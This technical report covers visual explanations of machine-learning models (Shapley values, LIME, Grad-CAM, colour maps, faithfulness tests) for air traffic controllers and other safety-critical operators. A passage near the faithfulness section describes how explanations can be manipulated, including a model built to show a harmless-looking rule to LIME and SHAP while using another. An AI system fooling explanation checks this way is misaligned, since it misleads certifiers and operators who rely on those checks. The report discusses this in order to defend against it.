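# Visual and immersive explanations of machine-learning models for safety-critical operators

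## Operators, models and what an explanation has to do

Visual explanations of machine-learning models are pictures, charts, maps, animations and overlays that show why a model produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Operators, in this report, are people who control or supervise a live process in which a wrong decision can injure someone. Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft on converging tracks at the same altitude. A support tool flags the pair and proposes that one turn 20 degrees to the right. The controller has less than a minute to accept the turn or find an alternative.

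In that minute, the controller has time only for narrow questions: whether the turn keeps the two aircraft apart, whether the tool took account of a third aircraft to the north, and whether the tool tends to make errors in this sort of traffic. The engineer who built the tool has weeks to answer other questions, such as whether errors cluster around slow-climbing aircraft. An auditor or accident investigator may examine the same event months later and want to reconstruct all of the tool's inputs and outputs.

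### Two audiences for explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes this distinction in its March 2024 guidance, a concept paper on machine learning in aviation. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. It defines an explanation as the information itself. For a controller, a correct explanation does not meet these conditions if it arrives after the aircraft have passed each other or takes two minutes to read.

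EASA then divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability serves end users such as flight crew, controllers and maintenance engineers at work. Development explainability serves the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine it after the event. EASA puts these groups together because they all want a very detailed view of the inner workings: how inputs cause outputs, where the model's limits lie and what bias the data contain. An operational explanation should help end users anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done, and it should contribute to trust.

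EASA treats explanation as only one contributor to trust, along with the system's maturity, its predictability and the user's own experience of it. It notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not raise trust, and it should not. The controller needs appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September, names both over-trust and under-trust as hazards of these systems. The agency published a draft third issue of its concept paper in June 2026, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's walkthrough of the opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps the operational and development split.

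### Outputs, explanations and transparency

A machine-learning model is a function that maps inputs to outputs and whose parameters are set during training. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) distinguish models from algorithms in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Random forest is an algorithm, while the particular forest that results from training it with particular settings is a model. A model's output doesn't include reasons. It can be a class (these aircraft will conflict), a number (a delay of eleven minutes) or a proposed action (turn right 20 degrees).

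A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model proposed a particular turn for a particular aircraft at that moment. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases, for instance that closing speed usually affects the output more than aircraft type does. SafeOPS's *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM* (air traffic management) shows both for one airport, with the overall importance of the inputs beside a local explanation. The controller with under a minute to decide needs the local kind. Global explanations are better suited to training, where they help people learn what to expect of a tool. They are a poor guide to a single case, because an input that hardly matters on average, such as a rare weather warning, can determine the output when it appears.

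*ARTIMATION*, a project page from the European air traffic research body SESAR Joint Undertaking, distinguishes transparency, which is understanding how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, which is understanding a decision after the fact. Many other writers use transparency and explainability as synonyms. A short list of if-then rules is transparent because a person can trace an output through it by hand, but a deep neural network with millions of parameters is not, even if its owner publishes every one of them. Such a network is the usual example of a black box, which the project's coordinator, Mobyen Uddin Ahmed of Mälardalen University, described to SESAR Joint Undertaking as a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner mechanism they do not.

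A black box can still have explainability in EASA's sense, because a separate method can derive an explanation of its output. But that explanation may not match the computation that produced the output, and the degree to which it matches is called its faithfulness.

### The person at the screen

Operators already have a job to do when they receive an explanation, and human-factors research has three terms for what is going on in their minds.

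EASA uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. The controller perceives the situation (two aircraft, their heights and their speeds), comprehends what it means (the two will come too close) and projects what will happen next (where each will be in two minutes, with and without the proposed turn). A display can help at one level but not at another. For example, a picture of which inputs weighed most in the model's calculation may draw the controller's eye to the right aircraft, but it does not show where the proposed turn leads. EASA adds that only people have situation awareness in the proper sense, and it uses the term "situation representation" for machines.

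Mental workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and memory at a given moment, and reading an explanation adds to it. EASA therefore expects designers of systems that work alongside an end user to weigh operational need and level of detail against the mental effort of taking in the information. The added workload is likely to matter most in heavy traffic, when the controller has the least attention to spare.

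A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, good enough to predict what it will do next. Operators form one of every tool they use, with or without explanations (for example, "it always turns the faster aircraft"), and a good explanation can correct it. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues on military uses of AI, uses the term more broadly, for the picture of the situation that people and machines in a team have to share, and lists sharing it as an open research problem.

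### From computation to action

Five steps lie between the model's arithmetic and the controller's instruction to the pilot. Each can fail in its own way.

1. The model computes an output. The output may be wrong, for instance because the traffic resembles nothing in the training data. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, note that image classifiers often attach high confidence to such unfamiliar inputs.
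2. A method derives an explanation. The explanation may be unfaithful: it gives closing speed as the reason for the turn when the calculation depended on altitude.
3. A designer draws the explanation. The drawing may distort it, as when a colour scale stretches a trivial difference between two inputs into red against blue.
4. The operator reads the drawing. The operator may misread it, and take a red patch for danger when it marks the input that weighed most.
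5. The operator acts. Here the failure may be overtrust: the controller notices that something looks off and accepts the turn anyway, because the tool has been right all morning.

The controller sees the drawing but not the computation behind it, so an incorrectly derived explanation looks the same on screen as a correct one. A person can judge in under a minute whether an explanation seems reasonable (its plausibility), but has almost no way to judge whether it is faithful to the model. This is the main reason to separate deriving an explanation from drawing it when reading the research.

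Even specialists usually trust visualizations more than they should. One popular technique, t-SNE, flattens data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) warns that these maps can mislead, especially people who do not know how such techniques work, which would include controllers.

Errors can also cancel out. An unfaithful explanation might look so strange that the controller rejects a turn that was in fact bad, and a trial that counted only correct decisions would record this as a success for the explanation. So it matters which step a test examines. Researchers can test the computation by comparing outputs with known answers, and the derivation by changing the inputs that the explanation presents as decisive and checking whether the output changes. Asking operators to predict the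 model's next output tests whether they have read the display correctly and learned from it. Testing how they use that knowledge requires a trial in which they make decisions, preferably under time pressure.

Lavigne and colleagues argue that end users want tools they can simply rely on, and that explanation is often only "a necessary crutch" for them. They make an exception for complex, high-stakes decisions, such as those in medical diagnosis and aeronautics, but insist that explanation must then be part of the design from the start and cannot rescue an unreliable model. They seem right that reliability should come first, since better visual explanations will not save the controller much trouble if the model often fails. Air traffic control still needs explanation, though, because even a very reliable tool will sometimes propose a bad turn, and the controller who accepts it gives the instruction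 to the pilot.

### How visual analytics met explainable AI

Visual analytics is the use of interactive visual interfaces to support analytical reasoning. It comes from research on human-computer interaction, whereas explanation methods came largely from machine learning. Explanation methods produce large quantities of numbers, and visual analytics lets a person sort, filter and compare them, and bring in knowledge that the model does not have.

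DARPA, the research agency of the United States military, helped bring visualisation and explainable AI together. According to Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, its Explainable AI programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Their survey on using visualisation to raise trust in models drew on 200 papers from a twelve-year period, and Chatzimparmpas reports 542 for the later edition. Visualisation also entered work on safety engineering. Houben and colleagues put visual analytics first in their chapter on interpretability, ahead of the attribution methods that colour the pixels of an image.

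Most of this work, however, was intended for people other than operators. Chatzimparmpas classes 424 of the 542 papers as aimed at practitioners or domain experts, but his own dashboards help a person clean data, choose input features, tune settings, and debug and compare models. Their users are improving a model and can spend an afternoon on it. In EASA's terms, this is development explainability, whatever the user's profession. Lavigne and colleagues likewise say that displays for staff who monitor an organisation's computer security have different requirements from developer dashboards, which concentrate on training data and model internals.

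The evidence of benefit was thin too. Of the 542 papers, 196 contain no evaluation of the visualisation, although that share has fallen since the earlier edition. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 27 people how visualisation might raise trust in models. The answers were largely favourable, but nearly all the respondents had trained in computer science or a related field, so the answers are evidence only about people who build and use models at a desk. Almost all the papers (538) use two-dimensional displays, and only nine use three-dimensional ones.

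ARTIMATION's plan was unusual against that background. The project ran from January 2021 to December 2022 with just under a million euros from the European Union. Mälardalen University in Sweden coordinated it, and partners included the French civil aviation school ENAC, the Italian firm Deep Blue and Sapienza University in Rome. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the project aimed to address the opacity of automated systems in air traffic management with tools based on data-driven storytelling and immersive analytics, and to assess how effective different visualisations were. Data-driven storytelling presents data or a decision as an ordered sequence of annotated views. Immersive analytics puts the data into virtual, augmented or mixed reality, where the user moves around or within the display.

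A story fixes the order in which the viewer sees the facts, which suits someone in a hurry, whereas an immersive display lets the viewer look around freely, which suits someone with time, such as a trainee reviewing an exercise. ARTIMATION aimed to combine the two. *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes users following explanations through headsets linked to three-dimensional visualisation tools.

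The project built one tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft and another for predicting delays. CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, the project's second-year report, lists three levels of explanation for the conflict tool: a black box, a heatmap and a storyboard. The team also developed a brain-computer interface that could switch between levels according to the operator's workload and stress. The report claims operational feasibility and "partial trust" for the prototypes. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a successor project, TRUSTY, applies visual analytics, storytelling and immersive analytics to remote digital towers, for tasks such as monitoring runways and taxiways.

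Some of the trials with controllers explained an optimisation algorithm rather than a learned model, which limits what they show. The methods that CORDIS lists for ARTIMATION include one such optimiser, the genetic algorithm. It generates candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones, recombines and alters them, and repeats. Because a programmer wrote the scoring rule, the question "why this turn?" has a fairly definite answer: it scored better than the other candidates the search tried, and a designer can show some of those on the screen. A neural network trained on past traffic has no such written rule to point to. The findings about how controllers read a storyboard, or whether they follow bad advice, may well hold for learned models too, but the trials provide no evidence that anyone can derive a faithful explanation from a neural network.

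## Heatmaps and charts of which inputs mattered

In place of a written scoring rule, most methods for explaining a learned model offer an estimate of how much each input contributed to one output. The result is a set of attributions, one number per input. A designer can draw them as bars, usually with the largest at the top, or spread them as colours over an image to make an attribution heatmap. (ARTIMATION's heatmap for controllers was something else: it coloured the routes that the optimiser had explored.)

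*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, warns against reading attributions as causes. An attribution describes the model's arithmetic relative to some reference case. Using it to predict what would happen if someone changed the input in the real world requires further assumptions about the data, which researchers rarely state. An operator who sees "late inbound aircraft: 18 minutes" can easily assume that an on-time aircraft would save 18 minutes.

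### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. SHAP, a popular family of explanation methods, treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the winnings.

A hypothetical model uses two inputs to predict how late a flight will leave: the weather at the airport and whether the aircraft is running late on its previous flight. Today there is a storm and the aircraft is running late.

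| Inputs available to the model | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes |
| Weather only | 16 minutes |
| Late inbound aircraft only | 22 minutes |
| Both | 40 minutes |

The two inputs together raise the prediction by 30 minutes, and the explanation has to divide those minutes between them. The difficulty is that the answer depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. If the weather comes first, it adds 6 minutes (from 10 to 16) and the late aircraft then adds 24 (from 16 to 40). If the late aircraft comes first, it adds 12 minutes and the weather then adds 18. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

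- weather: (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 minutes
- late inbound aircraft: (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 minutes

These add up to 30, as they should. For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the full set of d inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are available. The term in square brackets is how much the prediction changes when input i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

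The resulting chart has a bar of 12 minutes for the weather and a bar of 18 for the late aircraft, but it doesn't show how much of each bar comes from the two occurring together. The weather alone adds 6 minutes and the late aircraft alone adds 12. The remaining 12 of the 30 minutes appear only when both inputs are present, perhaps because a storm slows the quick turnaround that a late aircraft needs. Statisticians call this an interaction. The Shapley formula splits it equally, adding 6 minutes to each bar (6 + 6 = 12 for the weather and 12 + 6 = 18 for the late aircraft).

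A second model could predict 10, 22, 28 and 40 minutes for the same four rows. Its inputs don't interact, but its bars are also 12 and 18 minutes long. If a supervisor distrusts the weather report and wants the prediction without it, the first model's prediction falls by 18 minutes, to 22, and the second's falls by 12, to 28, even though the weather bar is 12 minutes long in both charts.

A designer could draw the interaction as a third bar, giving 6, 12 and 12, but with many inputs there are too many pairs to draw. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) instead puts a global chart beside the explanations of single cases. The global chart has two bars per input, one for the input's effect by itself across the data and one for its total effect, including interactions. A large gap between the bars means the input acts mostly in combination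 with others. This is a useful warning, but an operator can't tell from the gap which other input is involved or whether the interaction matters for today's flight.

The meaning of "weather only" depends on how the method fills in the missing input, since a model needs a value for every input. One definition uses values from the whole dataset, as if lateness had nothing to do with weather. Another uses values that usually accompany a storm, when more inbound aircraft run late. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. Under the second definition, the two middle rows of the table might both become 24 minutes, and both bars would then be 15. The chart would no longer show the late aircraft as the main reason for the delay, even though the model and the flight had not changed.

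Exact attributions also take too much computation when there are many inputs, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs already make more than a million groups. TreeSHAP avoids the problem for models built from decision trees by using the structure of the trees. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples some of the groups instead. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that a second run on the same input therefore gives slightly different attributions. A controller who opened the same explanation twice could see the bars change. The designer can prevent this by using the same random numbers each time, but the attributions remain just as uncertain.

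### LIME's local model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that imitates it near a single case. The simple stand-in is a surrogate model. LIME makes many altered copies of the flight, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the real flight. It then fits a linear formula

$$g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

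to those predictions, choosing the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. The coefficients w are the attributions.

A simplified version for the delay example uses four altered copies of the flight, which hide the weather, the late aircraft, both or neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 7 minutes, plus 12 for the weather, plus 18 for the late aircraft. The coefficients match the Shapley values. But the formula gives 37 minutes for the real flight, where the model predicts 40, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent the interaction between the two inputs.

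However, LIME gives more weight to nearby copies. If a copy's weight halves with each input it lacks, the coefficients become 14 and 20. One chart can therefore show 12 and 18 and another 14 and 20 without either being wrong. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula, using weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

The real LIME draws its copies from ranges of raw values, such as wind speeds. For images, it cuts the picture into segments and blanks some of them. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to photographs of diseased and damaged grain. Cutting the same photograph into different segments changed the explanation, and an operator looking at it would have no reason to suspect that the segments mattered.

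### Grad-CAM for images

Suppose a camera at a remote tower sends a picture of the runway to a network that classifies it as "vehicle on runway". Networks of the usual kind for images, convolutional networks, pass the picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing how strongly some pattern is present in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) builds its heatmap from the feature maps of one layer, typically the last convolutional one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lays out the procedure:

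1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of each feature map, meaning how much the score would change if that cell changed slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and set everything below zero to zero.
4. Enlarge the coarse result to the size of the picture.

In symbols, as *VG-TIE* (2026) gives them with minor differences of notation, the weight of map k for class c is

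$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{u,v}}$$

and the heatmap is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

where y is the class score, A is a feature map with H rows and W columns, and ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero.

The coarse grid limits the detail a heatmap can show. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Its maps highlight the right part of the hand but cannot separate one finger from the next. A vehicle at the far end of a runway might fit in the same cell as the sign beside it, and the controller would not be able to tell from the heatmap which of the two had raised the score.

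Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class, so the controller sees only what made "vehicle on runway" more likely. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a variant for numerical outputs that keeps the negative values and colours them blue.

Methods that use the name "Grad-CAM" do not all perform the same computation. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others (its attention). *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, found that several methods with "Grad-CAM" in their description apply gradients directly to the attention values and skip the averaging in step 2. Buyers of a tool with "Grad-CAM explanations" should ask the supplier for the formula.

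### From numbers to colours

*A Tutorial on Explainable Image Classification for Dementia Stages* (2024) gives a typical recipe for turning the output of these formulas into a heatmap: rescale the values to run from 0 to 255, apply a colour map such as Jet, and lay the coloured result over the image. The rescaling alone can change what the heatmap appears to show.

**Normalisation.** If the software scales each picture to its own maximum, the largest attribution always gets the strongest colour, however small it is. Tětková and colleagues point out that two explanations can then look equally strong even though their values differ drastically. Similarly, if each bar chart stretches to fit its longest bar, a flight with attributions of 1.2 and 1.8 minutes looks the same as one with 12 and 18. Tětková and colleagues propose using one fixed scale for a whole set of explanations. They set its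 top at the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, so that a few extreme values do not make everything else pale.

*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) found that its maps, which share a common scale, faded as the model's confidence fell, while maps from the other methods it compared did not. This matters a lot to an operator because, with separate scaling, a bright red patch can appear whether the model is guessing or nearly certain.

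The jet colour scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and its brightness rises and falls along the way, so equal steps in the numbers don't look equal. Colour conventions also conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) uses red for inputs that push the model towards a class and blue for those that push it away. Tětková and colleagues use green for positive values and red for negative ones. A controller who used both displays would have to read red in opposite ways.

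Designers often hide values below a threshold to reduce clutter. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024), for example, sets everything below 0.3 of the maximum to zero. This leaves a neat patch on a clean background, which makes the model seem to depend on one object when a third of its evidence may have come from faint areas all over the image.

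Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the way a saliency map is drawn matters to people. They made Grad-CAM maps for photographs and drew them as masks that show only the areas above a threshold, as contour lines, and as continuous heatmaps. Ninety people took part, 30 for each style. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and picked those that captured the object in the photograph.

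As the true overlap between map and object grew, people accepted more versions, but the number rose about twice as fast for contours and heatmaps as for masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant with heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions and a participant with masks accepted three. People also accepted a map that spilled over the edges of an object more readily than one that covered only part of it. The participants were laypeople comparing a map with an object, so the study shows that drawing style changes how reasonable an explanation looks, but not whether any style helps people predict what the model will do.

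**Smoothing.** When software enlarges a 14-by-14 grid, it usually blends neighbouring cells, which makes the map look more precise but adds no information. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with human participants, found only two that varied how the maps looked. In one, it made no difference whether the display used a heatmap or blurred the unimportant areas. In the other, people were more accurate with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones, so real detail may help, but smoothing a coarse map does not add any.

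**Number of inputs shown.** A delay model might have 20 inputs and a chart might have room for five. If the 15 missing inputs contribute 2 minutes each, the chart leaves out half an hour of the predicted delay. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference, so one extra bar for "all other inputs" can account for the rest. This bar also shows the operator when the five named inputs explain only a small part of the difference.

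The way engineers prepare an input can matter as much as the number of bars in the chart. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* examined the effect of replacing an exact number, such as a person's age, with a band. Between 0.8 and 5.8 per cent of predictions switched class and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the SHAP explanation was materially different in most cases.

### The CUE study of colour maps

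*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on heatmap colour. Its CUE model describes how people understand an explanation by perceiving its parts, comprehending its content and interpreting what it shows about the machine-learning model. The researchers recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the classifier had got each image right. They also rated their confidence, their effort and how efficient the process felt.

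Each participant saw heatmaps from one of three methods (Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer). All participants saw three colour maps: BWR, a strong blue-white-red; Coolwarm, a softer blue to red; and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin, while average confidence was 73 per cent. The paper reports that colour did not affect accuracy. However, for each colour map, its published tests compare the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, with the 377 who did not. They do not compare one colour map with another.

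People with an impairment performed no better or worse than those without, but they reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. Cividis did not eliminate these differences. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (no overlap), the difference in efficiency was 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm.

The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are far too large for gaps of that size between groups of 377 and 78, so either fewer people rated those two maps or the table contains an error. Hardly anyone could do the task, so a better colour map had little chance to improve the results. The study does support the modest practical rule of testing a palette on the people who will use it, because a label such as "accessible" does not guarantee that it will suit them. Participants' high confidence despite chance-level accuracy is perhaps more worrying for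 a control room, and it has little to do with colour.

### Whether the picture matches the model

All these choices affect how plausible an explanation looks, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives medical examples. A heatmap may cover a tumour even though changes to that part of the scan hardly affect the prediction, which can mislead a clinician. A faithful heatmap may highlight something medically irrelevant because the model relied on it. The faithful heatmap would be more useful, even though it would look wrong to a doctor.

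In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for image heatmaps. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), they worried that a heatmap method might behave like an edge detector. An outline of a dog looks like a sensible explanation for the label "dog", even if it depends only on the photograph and not on the model. One check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. Another check randomises the training data.

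*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* reports that Grad-CAM passed the basic checks. It also passed in the sign-language work, where the maps became nearly uniform once the last part of the network was randomised. Other methods still fail, including SplitLRP. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, the SplitLRP maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

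The check has its own critics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes revisions by Binder and colleagues (2023) and Hedström and colleagues (2024). Hedström and colleagues average the result over slightly noisy versions of each input to make it more stable. Starting at the output is itself a weakness, because the early layers keep their learned filters for a while, so some resemblance between the maps is expected.

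The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a failure. But their most important tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests a pass. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. A supplier's claim that an explanation "passed the sanity checks" is therefore weak evidence unless the supplier also gives the measure used and the layers randomised. Even a genuine pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that it represents the model correctly.

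Other researchers showed that explanations can be deliberately manipulated. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Zhang and by Dombrowski, each with co-authors, in which invisibly small changes to an image altered its heatmap. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that produce almost any desired map while barely changing the prediction. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues manipulated the model instead of the image. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, many of which would never occur in reality. The model's owner can exploit this by building in one rule for realistic cases and a harmless-looking rule for artificial ones, so that the explanation shows the harmless-looking rule.

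One response is to fill in missing inputs only with values that fit the known ones, so that the artificial cases look more like real ones. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating how all the inputs relate to one another, which is hard when there are many. Tampering is a greater danger in certification than in daily operation. A controller has no particular reason to expect it, but an authority that accepts a supplier's explanations as evidence about the model should not let the supplier alone choose the explanation method.

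Most current tests of faithfulness work by deletion. The tester removes the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and records the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should drop quickly. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the same parts in order.

Poolpol and colleagues ran both tests on seven methods, using a transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They found that the results depended on how they removed image patches. When they painted the patches black, deleting them in Grad-CAM's order scored 0.347 and deleting them in random order scored 0.355 (lower is better), so Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

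This is probably because a scan with black squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's confidence falls no matter which squares the tester blacks out. At the top of the ranking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changed places depending on the kind of removal, by margins well within the statistical uncertainty.

A heatmap's appearance did not predict its score. For a malignant scan, all the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely. For a scan without a lesion, the two best methods produced heatmaps that looked different. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the scans correctly, so its ranking of methods may not apply to other systems. Its lesson about testing probably applies more broadly, and is directly relevant to any supplier who quotes a single faithfulness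 score.

### When methods disagree

Two methods that both look faithful often disagree about which inputs mattered. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation.

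*GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources of disagreement between methods, and the delay example contains both. One is how methods treat interactions. In the example, the shared 12 minutes led to bars of 12 and 18 with one set of weights and 14 and 20 with another. The other is how methods treat inputs that tend to occur together, which changed the bars from 12 and 18 to 15 and 15. *GRANITE* proposes dividing the data into regions where these influences are small, so that the methods agree within each region.

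Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the attributions differed. After a software update, a tool could therefore give operators the same advice as before but different reasons for it, and a controller who had learned what to expect from the old explanations would have to learn the new ones.

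Sarpong and Commey conclude that "which explanation is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, because each method answers a slightly different one. That is right for 12 and 18 against 14 and 20, but too generous as a general rule. A map that stays the same when the network is randomised is a bad explanation of that network under any definition, and random noise is error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* first measured each method's noise by running it repeatedly on unchanged inputs. When the inputs changed from exact ages to age bands, SHAP's attribution for age moved by more than its own noise in all six test conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. Without the noise measurement, a chart comparing the methods would have mixed real differences with sampling noise.

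### Several methods on one screen

Tětková and colleagues try to make use of disagreement between explanation methods by putting their results on a common scale and averaging them into one map. By many of their measures, the average did better than a method picked at random. It gives the operator a single picture, but it also hides the fact that the methods disagreed.

The opposite approach is to show the disagreement between methods. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) places TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for one model, a random forest. Each method has its own panel, with a row for every input and columns that divide the input's range into bands, for example from low to high speed. Red cells push the model towards a class and blue cells push it away. The size of the square in each cell shows how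 many of the forest's if-then rules use that band. The idea is that a cell that is dark red with a large square in all three panels deserves more confidence than one that is red in one panel and blue in another.

Their example is a model that recognises what fishing vessels are doing from their movements. It was right 97 per cent of the time, and the researchers extracted 9,515 rules from it. The methods gave similar results for speed but not for how much a vessel's path curves. Low curvature counted against "moving forward" in TreeSHAP, but in favour of it in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules. The researchers sided with the majority, since a vessel under way normally sails fairly straight.

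Finding the contradiction is useful, but the way they resolve it is questionable. They chose the answer that is plausible given what people know about ships, but the model may have learned something odd about curvature, in which case TreeSHAP would be correct. TreeSHAP also computes exactly what KernelSHAP estimates, at least if both fill in missing inputs in the same way, so when the two disagree, their settings should be checked before deciding by how many methods agree.

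The later *XALIGN* version adds a case from meteorology and a small evaluation, and says that agreement between methods does not make the model correct. Two experts in visualisation and one in meteorological data tried the display in individual sessions. All three agreed that they could identify the important inputs and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who had the least background in explanation methods, found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions. This is understandable, because a large square means that many rules mention a band, not that the band strongly affects the output.

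None of the three was an operator, and none had to decide under time pressure. A controller with less than a minute to accept a turn could not compare three panels, and would have no basis for choosing between TreeSHAP and LIME if they differed. More fundamentally, *XALIGN* shows averages over many test cases in its cells, so even a controller with plenty of time could not learn why the tool proposed a particular turn for a particular aircraft.

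An analyst could still use such a display before the tool enters service. Working with an experienced controller, the analyst could find the inputs for which the methods give conflicting results, check whether noise or different definitions are responsible, and keep unreliable attributions off the operational screen. The controller's chart might then need only a small mark beside any bar that changes greatly from one method to another. A trial in realistic traffic would be needed to find out whether controllers would use that mark or stop noticing it after a week.

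## Displays of the actions open to the operator

A solution-space display shows the controller which actions are safe and which are unsafe in the present situation, with the system's proposal among them. The controller can see from it whether a 20-degree turn keeps two aircraft apart. An attribution would not show this, even if every method agreed on it, because it describes the model rather than the traffic.

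In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft from the top of a 40-by-40-mile grid to the bottom, around a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles. They explained its choices with bars showing how sensitive the network's score for its preferred action was to each input. As the aircraft passed the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates became the tallest. They do not report testing the bars on people.

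The tall bars indicate that the network was reacting to the zone, but not which side to pass it on or how far to turn. A solution-space display could show both without using the network. The centre of the zone lies 19 miles from the starting point, so the headings that enter the zone are those within about 15 degrees of the direct line to its centre (the sine of the limiting angle is 5/19).

### Ecological interface design

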